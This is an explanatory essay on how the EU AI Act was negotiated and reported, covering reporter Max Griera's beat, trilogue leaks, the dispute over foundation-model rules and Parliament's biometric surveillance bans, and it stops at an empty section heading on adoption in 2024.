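# Max Griera and the reporting of the EU AI Act's negotiation and adoption

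## Who Max Griera is and what the record shows of the AI Act reporting

Max Griera is a political reporter in Brussels who covers the European Parliament for the news organisation POLITICO Europe. He previously worked at Euractiv, a news site that specialises in EU policy. The AI Act is the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024. Under the Act, the more harm an AI system could do, the more its makers and users must do to control it. A few uses are banned outright. The Commission describes the Act on its *AI Act* page as "the first-ever legal framework on AI".

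A search for articles on the AI Act under Griera's byline from 2023 onward found none. This doesn't show what he thinks of the law. It also doesn't prove that he never wrote about it, because some of his Euractiv work went into a daily newsletter, where items are easy to miss.

### From Euractiv to POLITICO

The fullest account of Griera's career is a short hiring notice, Talking Biz News' *Politico Europe hires Griera as EU reporter*. He studied EU law and sociology at Maastricht University. At Euractiv he covered EU politics and institutions, wrote stories for The Capitals, the site's morning newsletter, and coordinated its correspondents. POLITICO hired him to cover Parliament.

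The notice is undated, but the screenshot above it dates from 15 July 2024, so the hire probably became public at about that time. Parliament had passed the AI Act on 13 March 2024, ministers gave the final approval on 21 May, and the text appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July. Griera was therefore very probably still a Euractiv reporter at both final votes. He may have started at POLITICO some weeks before or after the notice, but the estimate would have to be about two months off for him to have joined before even the later vote. If this dating is right, other people wrote POLITICO's articles on the passage of the Act.

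Griera's bylines at both employers fit the beat. The headline of Griera's Euractiv story, *EU Parliament continues sidelining Irish Gaelic and Maltese languages*, is openly critical of the institution. Cyrus Engerer, then a Maltese MEP (member of the European Parliament), reposted the story on his own website among his press coverage. The most recent example at POLITICO is *EU Parliament chief seeks probe into Russia-friendly lawmaker* (Griera, 2026), from 16 June. Both stories are about Parliament as a place and the conduct of the people who run it, whereas a technical regulation would normally go to a different desk.

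### Who covered the Act at Euractiv

Euractiv had such a desk. Luca Bertuzzi, its technology editor in 2023, led the site's reporting on the AI Act, so a Euractiv scoop from the negotiations is more likely to have come from him or his team than from Griera. Other outlets often credit a story to "Euractiv" without naming the reporter, which makes it easy to credit the wrong person. In his best-known leak, Bertuzzi posted the final compromise text on 22 January 2024, eleven days before the member states' ambassadors voted on it.

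The desk also made a podcast, Euractiv's *The Tech Brief*, which covered the week's European technology news. One guest was Andrea Renda, a researcher at the think tank CEPS, who had worked on the Act since its conception and had advised EU policymakers during the negotiations. Renda gave an insider's view of the law's main challenge and of what the negotiators could still improve. Renda was a typical guest for this subject, because most of the people who could explain the talks had some part in them.

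### Sourcing in the stories on related subjects

A few stories on the related subjects of corruption, spyware and political advertising show how Griera and his colleagues source their work, but they are not evidence about anyone's coverage of the AI Act.

The clearest case is Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company. A Bluesky post credits a POLITICO story of March 2025 to three reporters, Braun, Griera and Munster. *Brussels expands probe into alleged bribery of MEPs and staff by Huawei*, in the trade magazine Mobile Europe, summarised the story together with work by the investigative outlet Follow the Money. Belgian prosecutors were investigating whether Huawei had made illegal payments to eight MEPs who signed an open letter to three European Commissioners in January 2021. The letter argued against the "politicisation" of 5G networks and dismissed security worries about them as unsubstantiated.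 The letter is public, but the allegation that money lay behind it is unproven, and readers depend on POLITICO and Follow the Money for the state of the investigation.

Two months later, POLITICO relied more on closed-door accounts when it reported that Belgian investigators had bugged a corporate box that Huawei rented at Anderlecht's football stadium. Griera posted this story too, but a post alone doesn't show that he reported it. Mezha's *Belgium tapped stadium to spy on Huawei lobbying in European Parliament* attributes the bugging claim to three sources familiar with the investigation. Mohylevets's *Belgium bugged a football stadium to monitor the bribery of European Parliament* also cites POLITICO's sources for the claim that prosecutors would ask Parliament to lift the immunity of a group of its members. MaltaToday's *Anderlecht corporate box at centre of Huawei corruption probe bugged*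 reports that the Maltese MEP Daniel Attard had announced on the record that same week that he had asked Parliament to lift his own immunity after learning of an allegation against him. His announcement supports the claim about immunity but not the one about bugging.

Named lawmakers do most of the talking in a Euractiv story of October 2023, about what Parliament should do after its inquiry into Pegasus and similar spyware. The retelling in The European Conservative's *EU Parliament Wants Further Spyware Investigation* credits the interviews to Euractiv and not to an individual, so they count here as the outlet's work. The framing is a disagreement among MEPs:

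- Saskia Bricmont, a Green, said that the Commission had the competence to act and lacked the political will.
- Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch liberal, hoped for a new special committee before the elections of June 2024.
- Jeroen Lenaers, who had chaired the inquiry for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), preferred to keep pressing the Commission to carry out the existing recommendations. Several other members agreed with Lenaers.

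The difference from the Huawei stories probably has more to do with the subject than with the reporters, because politicians in an open policy dispute want to be named and people close to a criminal investigation usually do not.

Griera's post of 7 November 2023 gave spring 2024 as the start of new EU rules for political advertising, while the European Commission (2025) dates their effect to 10 October 2025. It would be harsh to call the post simply wrong, because the law entered into force in April 2024, although most of its duties applied only eighteen months later. Still, a reader of the post could have expected labels on political adverts before the June 2024 elections, and the general duty to label them came too late for that. Readers of AI Act coverage could make the same mistake, since that law also applied in stages.

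### How the Act became law

Only the Commission can propose an EU law of this kind. Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the member states sit, then each settle a position, and the law passes only if both approve the same text. They usually agree on that text in trilogues, which are closed negotiations between Parliament, Council and Commission. Parliament sends its rapporteurs, the members who lead its work on a law. The AI Act had two, Brando Benifei from Italy and Dragoș Tudorache from Romania. The presidency, the member state that chairs the Council for six months, negotiates for the Council. Spain held the presidency in the second half of 2023. The presidency negotiates under a mandate from Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors to the EU, and must return to Coreper if it wants to concede more.

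In the Council, a law like the AI Act needs the votes of 55% of member states, or 15 of the 27, and those states must have at least 65% of the EU's population. Blocking it takes at least four states with more than 35% of the population. Germany, France and Italy together have nearly half the population, so any fourth country would have been enough. This is why Eunews (2023), on the morning of the last scheduled trilogue, led its report with the obstacle of their resistance to rules on foundation models, the large AI models on which many applications can run.

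The main dates run as follows:

- **April 2018 to February 2020.** The law firm Pérez-Llorca (2024) starts its timeline here, with a Commission communication on AI, a coordinated plan and then a white paper.
- **21 April 2021.** The Commission published its proposal. A public consultation drew 304 responses by August.
- **December 2022.** The Council agreed its position.
- **May and June 2023.** Two parliamentary committees backed a draft mandate by 84 votes to 7, the count in the European Parliament's *AI Act* press release. The full Parliament followed on 14 June with 499 in favour, 28 against and 93 abstentions, as the advertising lawyers' alliance GALA (2023) recorded.
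- **14 June to 8 December 2023.** Trilogues opened on the day of Parliament's vote, with a second round due on 18 July, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs call on Commission to involve Parliament in work on global rules*. They ended in a political deal.
- **February to May 2024.** Coreper approved the final compromise on 2 February, which, as the legal site Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU’s Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) put it, dispelled fears that the German, French and Italian governments could still stop the law. Parliament and then the ministers gave the final votes.

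The text has since changed. In June 2026 Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone some of the duties and ban "nudifier" tools. *AI Act*, a later European Parliament press release, covers the vote.

### Why trilogue reporting relies on leaks

Trilogues have no press gallery and no public transcript. The negotiators work through a table with four columns, three for the institutions' opening positions and a fourth for the compromise wording. The first three are public, but reporters do not see the fourth as it is being filled in. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU's General Court held that Parliament cannot automatically refuse access to that column. But the institutions have 15 working days to answer a request, and can extend that deadline, so the negotiators may have rewritten the passage by the time an answer arrives. Investigate Europe's *EU affairs* pages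 describe Brussels decision-making in general as often secret.

Leaks fill the gap, and the structure of the Council makes them likely. Before each round, the presidency sends a paper to 27 delegations to find out what the member states could accept. One of those papers, dated 10 July 2023, reached the Brussels news agency Agence Europe within days. In it, the presidency asked governments whether they could be flexible on measures to support innovation and on Parliament's demand for an assessment of an AI system's effects on fundamental rights. The agency's headline, *Under ‘AI Act’, Council of the EU could accept European Parliament’s request*, was accurate, and it showed Parliament's negotiators, shortly before the talks on 18 July, that the Council might give way.

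A paper like this is strong evidence of what the presidency asked on a given day, but weak evidence of what the governments answered and even weaker evidence of what ended up in the law. Readers are further still from the original document when outlets report each other's leaks. In October 2023 the Spanish presidency wrote another paper, for the fourth trilogue, and the French outlet Contexte obtained it. Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) then reported on the paper, crediting Contexte's copy.

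People who leak documents usually want something. An official whose government dislikes a concession can leak it to warn people at home, and a presidency can leak a proposal to see who objects. Reporters rarely explain the motive because doing so could expose the source, so readers can only ask who gained from publication.

The same question applies to on-the-record statements. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, Spanish Presidency of EU Council confident of reaching an agreement* reports that, days before the December trilogue, the presidency was confident of a deal while some member states doubted that one was possible. Spain had just won a revised mandate on 1 December. Confidence was useful to Spain, whether or not it was justified, because its term ended that month and Belgium would then take over the file and any credit for closing it.

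After the talks ended, participants spoke freely, mostly to praise their own work. An account on estrelladura.eu, the website of the Spanish Socialist Estrella Durá, describes 36 hours of negotiation leading to the agreement of 8 December, with an "instrumental" role for the Spanish presidency and a contribution from the Spanish Socialist delegation. After Parliament's vote in March, the newsletter writer Scott Nover got an exclusive interview with Eva Maydell, an EPP member who had worked on the Act (Nover, in *How to govern the unknown*). Such accounts are easier to weigh than leaks because the sources are named, but those sources are defending a result.

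Official releases have their own slant. The European Parliament's *Political advertising* release, about the deal that Griera posted on, says that the public archive of adverts exists "on Parliament's insistence" and that MEPs "managed to include" a ban on foreign sponsors in the three months before a vote. Both measures are real, but the release gives only Parliament's version, and only the people in the room could say how hard the Council resisted them.

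## The dispute over rules for foundation models

The Commission barely addressed foundation models in its 2021 proposal. It placed the duties on the company that provides a finished AI system, and asked the developer of any model inside that system only to cooperate. The Council largely kept this approach in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. It extended some duties to general-purpose systems, but only to those that customers might use for high-risk purposes. A developer could have escaped those duties by excluding high-risk uses in its terms, as Kutterer pointed out in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (2024).

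### Three positions

Parliament's position of June 2023 went furthest. It would require developers of foundation models to identify and reduce the harm their models could foreseeably do to people's safety, health and basic rights, to the environment, or to democracy and the rule of law. Developers would also have to involve independent experts, document the risks they could not remove and, as Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament’s AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* noted, register their models in an EU database. Developers of generative models, which produce text, images or sound, would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data.

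MEPs' main argument was that it was unacceptable to exempt the most powerful AI and leave the regulatory burden to smaller companies, according to Euractiv's Bertuzzi (2024). In *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results*, the law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) made a similar economic argument that it is cheaper to fix a fault once in the model than a thousand times in the products built on it. He cited an estimate that compliance would add roughly 1% to the development costs of models just below the most advanced ones.

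Italy, France and Germany made the opposing case in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a non-paper, which is an informal document that governments circulate to press a position. The three governments welcomed the Act but wrote that it "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". On this view, the risk comes from what people do with a model, so the law should regulate the uses. For the models themselves, they wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would have to publish a model card describing what a model can do, its limits and how they tested it. A governance body could check the cards. There would be no sanctions at first, but a sanction system could follow if developers repeatedly broke the code and did not correct the breaches. The governments explicitly opposed having two tiers of models.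 They also gave an industrial reason for their position, to let European companies emerge in a global race.

The Spanish presidency and the Commission tried to broker a compromise with the tiered approach, which would set basic rules for every foundation model and stricter ones for the most powerful. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, already worked this way, with extra rules for the largest platforms. The compromise would require Parliament to give up equal rules for all models and the three governments to accept binding law.

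### What the press reported, October to December 2023

None of the reports on these talks described here carries Griera's byline. Before the fourth trilogue, on 24 October, an unsigned story in Gulf News reported that negotiators backed extra constraints on the biggest AI systems. Its unnamed sources warned that the agreement was preliminary and that there was no written draft. The presidency's 17 October note to ambassadors, Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), supports them. It lists foundation models as a topic for political guidance, "without concrete drafting proposals".

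Reports of the meeting seem contradictory. The headline of Agence Europe's *Despite progress on foundation models, negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament* was fairly positive, while unnamed participants in Table.Media's *Negotiators make progress on AI Act* (2023) called the evening "very bumpy and sluggish". Both can be true, since the progress was limited but roughly as planned. According to IAPP's *Proposed AI Act negotiations enter final stages* (2023), in which the privacy professionals' association summarises a Euractiv report, the negotiators agreed only on general guidance about the more powerful models, which is about what the presidency had planned.

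In early November the talks moved on to draft text. On 7 November Euractiv revealed the presidency's first draft of the duties, and it later revealed the criteria that the offices of Benifei and Tudorache, Parliament's rapporteurs, had suggested for identifying the most powerful models. Both stories described papers meant for negotiators and MEPs, so they evidently rested on leaks. *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* (2023), a note by the law firm Akin Gump, covers a companion proposal to let only the Commission investigate and enforce some of the duties. The Council and Parliament also disagreed about who should define "most powerful". Kohn and van Neerven (2023) report in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?* that the Council wanted the Commission to do it within 18 months of the law's start, while Parliament wanted the criteria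 in the law itself.

On 10 November a technical meeting broke down. Several large countries, including France and Germany, asked the negotiators to withdraw the planned approach to models, and Parliament's representatives walked out, as IAPP's *Fate of EU AI Act faces critical moment in trilogue negotiations* later recounted. On 13 November, Table.Media also reported the breakdown. Other accounts suggest different dates. Kohn and van Neerven place the walkout at a Council working party on 9 November, but Parliament does not negotiate in the Council's working parties, so they have probably treated two meetings as one. Euronews' *EU AI Act* (2023), published on 19 November, credits Euractiv with reporting a walkout "on Friday", which readers would have taken to mean 17 November.

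The non-paper came out on 18 November, and the reporters who saw it disagreed about its effect. Andreas Rinke, in Reuters' *Exclusive-Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023), wrote that observers expected it to speed up the negotiations. He also quoted Germany's digital minister, Volker Wissing, and its economics state secretary, Franziska Brantner, who both defended the paper. Euractiv (2023) quoted an unnamed Parliament official who called it "a declaration of war". Thomas Mangin, in Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, thought a compromise was receding. He quoted Benifei, who had said three days earlier that leaving the matter to later secondary rules might unblock the talks but was "not the desired scenario". Events over the next nine days fitted Mangin's reading better than Rinke's.

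Rinke's quotations match the non-paper, which is now public. The Euronews version of the Reuters story is less accurate. Parliament had voted for legal duties on all foundation models, but Euronews reported that Parliament proposed in June a code of conduct that would at first bind only the major providers. Euronews also reported the three governments as arguing that lighter rules for small European firms would make those firms lose their customers' trust. That argument is not in the non-paper, although officials may have made it to Reuters separately.

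On 19 November the Commission proposed a compromise that kept the tiers, softened the duties and replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model". Another technical meeting on 27 November still failed to reach agreement. Mangin covered it in Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*, without saying who had described it to him. By his account, Parliament would accept a code of conduct only alongside basic legal duties for all models and binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for the riskiest. The presidency replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct.

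The presidency was more flexible than its message to Parliament, as Mangin reported it, suggested. The next day it sent the ambassadors a draft, in a second Council of the EU note under the same title, with legal duties for every general-purpose model and extra ones for models with systemic risk. Companies could use codes of practice to comply. Perhaps the presidency was holding back a concession until it had a mandate to offer it, or perhaps it saw duties that companies would meet through a code as no more than a code.

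The ambassadors discussed the draft on 1 December. Agence Europe's *Member States approve Presidency of EU Council’s revised negotiating mandate* reports that they approved the presidency's mandate for the last trilogue. Table.Media described intense talks in which France was still holding out for self-regulation and other countries were somewhat more flexible, but it gave no source for this account.

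### What the negotiators agreed

The December trilogue produced two tiers of rules. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Free and open-source models face lighter rules unless they pose systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the models, run adversarial tests on them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

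Article 51 sets the threshold between the tiers. *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* (Genna, 2024) quotes the passage, which presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities when its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or ten trillion trillion basic calculations. This figure is a total, though Kutterer's footnote explains it as operations per second. A provider can still argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

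The final rules differ from the draft that the ambassadors saw on 28 November in ways that favoured both sides:

| | Presidency draft, 28 November 2023 | Final rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute that triggers the presumption | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^25 operations |
| 10,000 registered business users in the EU | Enough for a second presumption | One factor for the Commission to consider |
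| Model evaluation | All general-purpose models | Only models with systemic risk |
| Code of practice | One way to show compliance | One way to show compliance |

The lower threshold brought more models into the strict tier, as Parliament wanted, but developers of all other models no longer had to carry out the evaluations in the presidency's draft. Hacker called the basic duties "extremely toothless" and wanted a threshold of 10^24, because at 10^25 he could count only GPT-4, possibly Google's Gemini and one or two more. France thought 10^25 was too low. Genna criticised the definitions, which are close to circular. A systemic risk is defined as one specific to high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities are defined as those that match the most advanced models. This leaves much to the Commission's judgement.

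### The ambassadors' vote and France's conditions

Coreper approved the final text unanimously on 2 February 2024. The most detailed account of the preceding weeks is Bertuzzi's, which relies largely on unnamed sources. France tried to delay the vote and gather enough opposition to change or even reject the deal. Belgium, which had taken over the presidency, offered the text as take-it-or-leave-it. Germany then stopped resisting because Wissing was isolated within the governing coalition. Italy held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, and wanted to avoid a public dispute. The French government was divided. The economy ministry objected to the deal, while the culture ministry wanted protection for rightsholders and the interior ministry was happy with the exceptions for the police.

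France agreed "with strict conditions", a phrase that also appears in Foo Yun Chee's Reuters report, which cited an unnamed EU diplomatic official. France wanted the Commission to apply the law in a way that protected trade secrets, avoided too much paperwork for companies with high-risk systems and did not hold back competitive European models. It also wanted a review of the threshold for systemic risk.

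Accounts differ on whether this was a success for France. Mangin reported in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* that France had obtained regular updates of the threshold and a mention of business secrecy in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles. The French economy ministry told him that France had come round "because we have been heard". The advocacy group Open Future wrote in *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) that France "backed down" on copyright transparency and on the threshold.

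Open Future's account is more accurate. Mangin's own source said that there were few last-minute changes, and Bertuzzi wrote that the operative text was already locked. Even the provision for updating the threshold was hardly new, since three weeks before the vote Kutterer had described the Commission's power to amend it. France may have won a promise that the Commission would use this power regularly. Otherwise, it got a chance to be heard on how the Commission would apply the law. ANSA's *EU countries reach agreement on AI* (2024) described this as postponing France's doubts to the implementation phase.

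### Was the whole law at risk?

Euractiv reported on 10 November 2023 that the entire law was in danger, and Kohn and van Neerven discussed whether it was at the end of that month. The concern was justified, because the three governments needed only one more country to block the law in the Council, and Parliament would soon break up for the June 2024 elections. Kohn and van Neerven put the practical deadline for a deal at around February. The law was still at risk after the December deal. Some countries discussed reopening the trilogue, according to Genna, and Kroet (2024) reported for Euronews that the outcome on 2 February was uncertain until the end.

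However, the three governments never asked anyone to drop the law. They began their non-paper by acknowledging the need for comprehensive regulation, and they objected to only one chapter. No other country publicly joined them in that objection. Austria and Slovakia filed statements with the February vote, but on other matters. The vote was unanimous, and Foo called it a foregone conclusion once France had given way.

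A unanimous vote is weak evidence that the law was never in danger, because governments that have already lost tend to join the majority. The opposition collapsed as soon as Germany changed its position on 30 January, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that France had not found a fourth partner. The law was probably at real risk of missing its deadline but much less likely to be rejected outright.

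### Did company lobbying explain the three governments' stance?

Foo's unnamed sources said that Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, two start-ups that develop foundation models, had been lobbying their governments. Kohn and van Neerven wrote of governments "under pressure from national AI companies". Jascha Bareis made the fullest case in *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), describing the non-paper as supporting a story the industry had long told about responsibility.

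Most of Bareis's evidence cannot show why the French government changed its position. The €97 million a year that he cites for technology lobbying in Brussels comes largely from American companies, and his count of lobbyists' meetings covers earlier laws. The three governments had suggested a body to check the model cards and left open the possibility of sanctions later. Both proposals were weak, but Bareis was wrong to write that the plan had no external check and no sanctioning mechanism.

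Lobbying went well beyond the start-ups. In October, Google (2023) had argued for regulating general-purpose AI only in high-risk applications, with a code of practice for the most advanced models, and had called compute thresholds unsuitable. The three governments proposed something similar a month later, but this doesn't show that Google persuaded them, since the idea was already common in the industry. Other groups took the opposite side. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* describes a letter supporting the presidency's plan.

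There are two better reasons to doubt that lobbying fully explains the non-paper. First, Italy signed it although, as Bertuzzi noted, the country had no leading AI start-up to defend, so lobbying explains Italy's position least well. Second, the position was older than the lobbying campaign. Mangin called it a U-turn, which is fair compared with the tiers that seemed close to agreement in October. But the Council had always wanted to regulate systems and their uses, and its formal position, adopted before Mistral was founded in 2023, had never put duties on models as such. The start-ups may well have hardened the French and German stance, but both governments wanted to protect them anyway.

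### How the rules stand now

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the code of practice that lets providers show compliance dates from July of that year. While the code was still in draft, the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) pointed out to the responsible commissioner that a model's reach, and not only its capabilities, can make it a systemic risk. Enforcement powers followed on 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, commission independent evaluations of a model and require a provider to reduce risks or, in extreme cases, withdraw the model (Future of Life Institute, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103*, 2026). Fines for refusing information or an evaluation can reach 3% of global annual turnover. The Office says it will still try technical talks with companies first. It was adding 38 staff for the work, according to McNeil's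 Associated Press report, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026). The report describes the Act itself as coming "into force" on 2 August, but the Act had been in force for two years, and the new part was the power to enforce these rules.

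## The dispute over biometric surveillance and the votes that adopted the law

Parliament was at odds with a few governments over foundation models, but biometric surveillance also divided Parliament itself. That dispute was already well under way when the trilogues opened. It concerned remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face is different because the phone only checks whether one willing person is its owner.

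### Live and after-the-fact identification

A live identification system captures a face, compares it and finds a match "without a significant delay", so the police can act while the person is still nearby. After-the-fact identification, which the law calls "post", runs the same comparison on recordings. The final text, published by the Council of the EU (2024), defines "post" identification as any remote identification that is not live. Short delays still count as live, so that nobody can avoid the rules by waiting briefly, but the definition does not specify a number of minutes.

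To find one person, a live system has to scan everyone who walks past. A search of recordings scans them too, but it usually starts after a crime, and a judge has time to consider the request first.

### The arguments for a ban and for exceptions

The Commission's 2021 proposal prohibited the police from using live identification in public spaces, with three exceptions. The police could use it to search for specific victims of crime, including missing children; to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack; and to find people suspected of serious offences. Most groups in Parliament wanted to delete the exceptions, while the EPP wanted to keep them.

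Both sides argued their case on 13 June 2023, in the debate transcribed in the European Parliament's *Législation sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2023). Benifei, one of the two rapporteurs, said that the cameras had no proven security benefit but proven risks of abuse, discrimination and error, especially for women, children and people who are not white. Marcel Kolaja asked members to imagine the worst politician in their country with a remote control for such a system. Kolaja's argument was probably the better one, because it holds even if the technology becomes accurate.

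Petar Vitanov, a Social Democrat, told a story about soldiers who fooled a Pentagon system by somersaulting or hiding in cardboard boxes. He concluded that criminals would escape and innocent people would suffer. But that system was supposed to detect people, not recognise faces, so the story is weak evidence about the cameras in dispute.

Jeroen Lenaers, speaking for the EPP, argued that every second counts when a child goes missing, and said that 76% of abducted children who do not survive die within three hours. That figure is a reason to search quickly, but it is not evidence that live identification would find a child in time. Neither Lenaers nor Benifei cited a trial of the cameras, so the debate did not settle whether they work.

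Lenaers's colleague Geoffroy Didier accused the left and the centre of putting ideology before safety, as Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on ‘AI Act’, EPP lobbying* reported. Opposition also came from Rob Rooken of the conservative ECR group, who opposed both live and after-the-fact identification. He predicted that the police would start by using it to look for terrorists and missing children, then move on to other suspects.

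The EPP had allies outside Parliament. Margrethe Vestager, a Commission vice-president, told the BBC that she supported live use of biometric surveillance in specific cases such as terrorism or missing children, according to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*. The campaign network European Digital Rights (EDRi) wrote in *EU AI Act: Deal reached, but too soon to celebrate* (2023) that member states had wanted more leeway for the police than they eventually got.

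### The votes of May and June 2023

When Parliament's two lead committees adopted the draft mandate on 11 May, the EPP lost a separate vote on biometric identification. As a concession to the group, the text still allowed police to identify people from recordings, with a court's permission, when prosecuting serious crimes.

The other groups thought this had settled the matter, but the week before the plenary vote the EPP tabled amendments to bring back the Commission's three exceptions for live use. Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso report in *MEPs endorse blanket ban on live facial recognition in public spaces* that Parliament rejected the amendments on 14 June and kept the ban by 335 votes to 235. It also rejected, by 327 to 233, an EPP recital stating that the benefits could outweigh the risks in extraordinary circumstances. Benifei said afterwards that it was better to respect pacts and that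 otherwise "you lose face."

Parliament then adopted the whole text by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Biometric Update wrote that MEPs had supported a full ban on live surveillance with 499 votes, confusing this result with the vote on the ban, which passed by a much narrower majority. Only 121 members voted against the whole text or abstained, so at least 114 of the 235 on the losing side of the biometric vote either backed the whole text or missed the final vote.

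The minutes in the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023) record that Tudorache, the other rapporteur, immediately asked to send the file back to committee for negotiations with the Council. Parliament had therefore not approved a law, although Biometric Update's headline implied that it had.

### What "ban" meant in June 2023

The Euronews headline by Liboreiro and Sanchez Alonso described a "blanket ban on live facial recognition", which was accurate because it included the word "live". They also quoted Tudorache on removing the police exceptions and explained that officers could still use recordings after a serious crime.

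Parliament's own press service was less careful, announcing a "full ban" on AI for biometric surveillance, emotion recognition and predictive policing in a release that Malta Business Weekly reprinted as *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. This was wrong for biometric surveillance, because of the exception for recordings, and for emotion recognition, which MEPs wanted to ban only in policing, border management, workplaces and education. The press service's earlier release on the May committee vote had described the same bans correctly, listing the settings and the exception.

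In *EU Parliament vote on AI Act*, a release for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch, Aszódi described rights groups' success more exactly than Parliament did, though such groups had a reason to exaggerate it. She distinguished the comprehensive ban on live biometric surveillance from the conditions for using recordings, and regretted that MEPs had not banned systems that profile migrants as potential threats. But she went too far in promising that the ban would protect public spaces, because the Council had not yet agreed to it.

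### The final trilogue

The negotiators had hoped to finish on Wednesday 6 December 2023 but reached a deal only late on Friday, according to The Next Web's *Inside the EU's tentative deal on world-first AI regulation* (2023). Reuters' *Europe reaches landmark deal on AI Act* (Foo, Coulter and Mukherjee, 2023) described a session of almost 24 hours followed by another of nearly 15. EDRi put the total at more than 36 hours, and Agence Europe's *European Parliament welcomes progress represented by agreement on legislation on artificial intelligence* (2024) put it at 37. The totals probably differ because the sources counted the breaks differently.

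Parliament's negotiators entered the talks with a mandate to ban live biometric identification without exceptions and left with three exceptions for the police. None of these accounts documents that Parliament accepted the exceptions in return for binding rules on foundation models, although the negotiators discussed the two subjects together.

Foo and her colleagues warned in another version of the Reuters story that unsettled details could change the law. The final text differs from *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the European Parliament's press release on the December deal. According to the release, police could act on a "specific and present" terrorist threat, but the final text also covers a foreseeable one. The release mentions searches for victims of three crimes, and the final text adds missing persons. Either the negotiators widened the exceptions after December or the press service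 simplified them in the release.

### From Parliament's bans to Article 5

Article 5 of the Act lists the prohibited practices. The table compares the article's main surveillance provisions with the amendments the European Parliament adopted in June 2023.

| Practice | Parliament, June 2023 | Final Article 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Live identification in public spaces | Banned for everyone, without exceptions | Banned only for law enforcement, with three exceptions |
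| After-the-fact identification | Banned, except for court-approved searches linked to a serious crime already committed | Not banned |
| Sorting people by biometric data | Banned for sensitive or protected characteristics, except in some therapy | Banned for inferring race, political opinions, trade union membership, beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, with an exemption for law enforcement |
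| Predicting crime | Banned when based on profiling or personality traits, including location or past crimes | Banned only when based solely on profiling or personality traits |
| Emotion recognition | Banned in policing, border management, workplaces and education | Banned in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Untargeted scraping of facial images for databases | Banned | Banned |
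| Social scoring | Banned for public and private bodies | Banned for public and private bodies |

Parliament won most clearly on the issues in the last two rows. The ban on scraping survived almost word for word. So did Parliament's extension of the social scoring ban to companies, which the Commission had proposed only for public authorities. The word "solely" considerably weakens the ban on predicting crime, because a system that combines a personality profile with other evidence may fall outside it. Article 5 also expressly allows systems that support a human assessment already based on verifiable facts about a crime.

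Parliament's ban would have covered shops and stadiums as well as the police, but the ban in Article 5 covers only law enforcement and leaves private use to the EU's data protection rules. The first row doesn't make this change clear, and neither Parliament's December release nor EDRi's summary pointed it out.

The police exceptions resemble those that the Commission proposed and the EPP failed to restore in June, but they are not identical:

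- **Victims and missing people.** The Commission would have allowed searches for specific potential victims of any crime. The final exception covers victims of abduction, trafficking and sexual exploitation, as well as missing persons.
- **Threats.** Both versions cover a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety. For terrorism, the final text also accepts a "genuine and foreseeable" threat, which need not be imminent.
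- **Suspects.** The Commission set the bar at offences on the list for European arrest warrants with a maximum sentence of at least three years. The final text has its own list of offences and requires a maximum of at least four years.

The safeguards are stricter than in the Commission's 2021 proposal. A court or an independent administrative authority must approve each use in advance. In an emergency the police may start first, but must ask for approval within 24 hours. The proposal would have let them ask afterwards, without a deadline. If approval is refused, the police must stop at once and delete the data and results. They must also assess the system's effect on fundamental rights and may use it only to confirm the identity of the person they are looking for. They cannot rely on the system's output alone to make a decision that harms someone legally.

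The exceptions also don't apply automatically. Each member state must decide whether to allow live identification at all, and can permit it for fewer purposes than Article 5 does. EDRi's Ella Jakubowska said that the law had "taken steps to legalise live public facial recognition across the bloc". The law does let countries legalise it, but "across the bloc" goes too far, because police use stays banned in any country that doesn't pass its own law allowing it.

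After the deal, Parliament's press service stopped using "ban" for biometric surveillance. It announced a "limitation" on police use and put live identification under a separate heading for law enforcement exemptions. This was accurate, but it did not mention that Parliament had asked for a full ban six months earlier. The Next Web used "narrow exception" in the line accompanying its headline. EDRi wrote of a ban "with several exceptions", which was more informative than either because it included both the rule and its exceptions. However, EDRi also described a "full ban" on emotion recognition in workplaces and education, which turned out to be too strong because the final text allowed medical and safety uses.

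### Adoption in 2024

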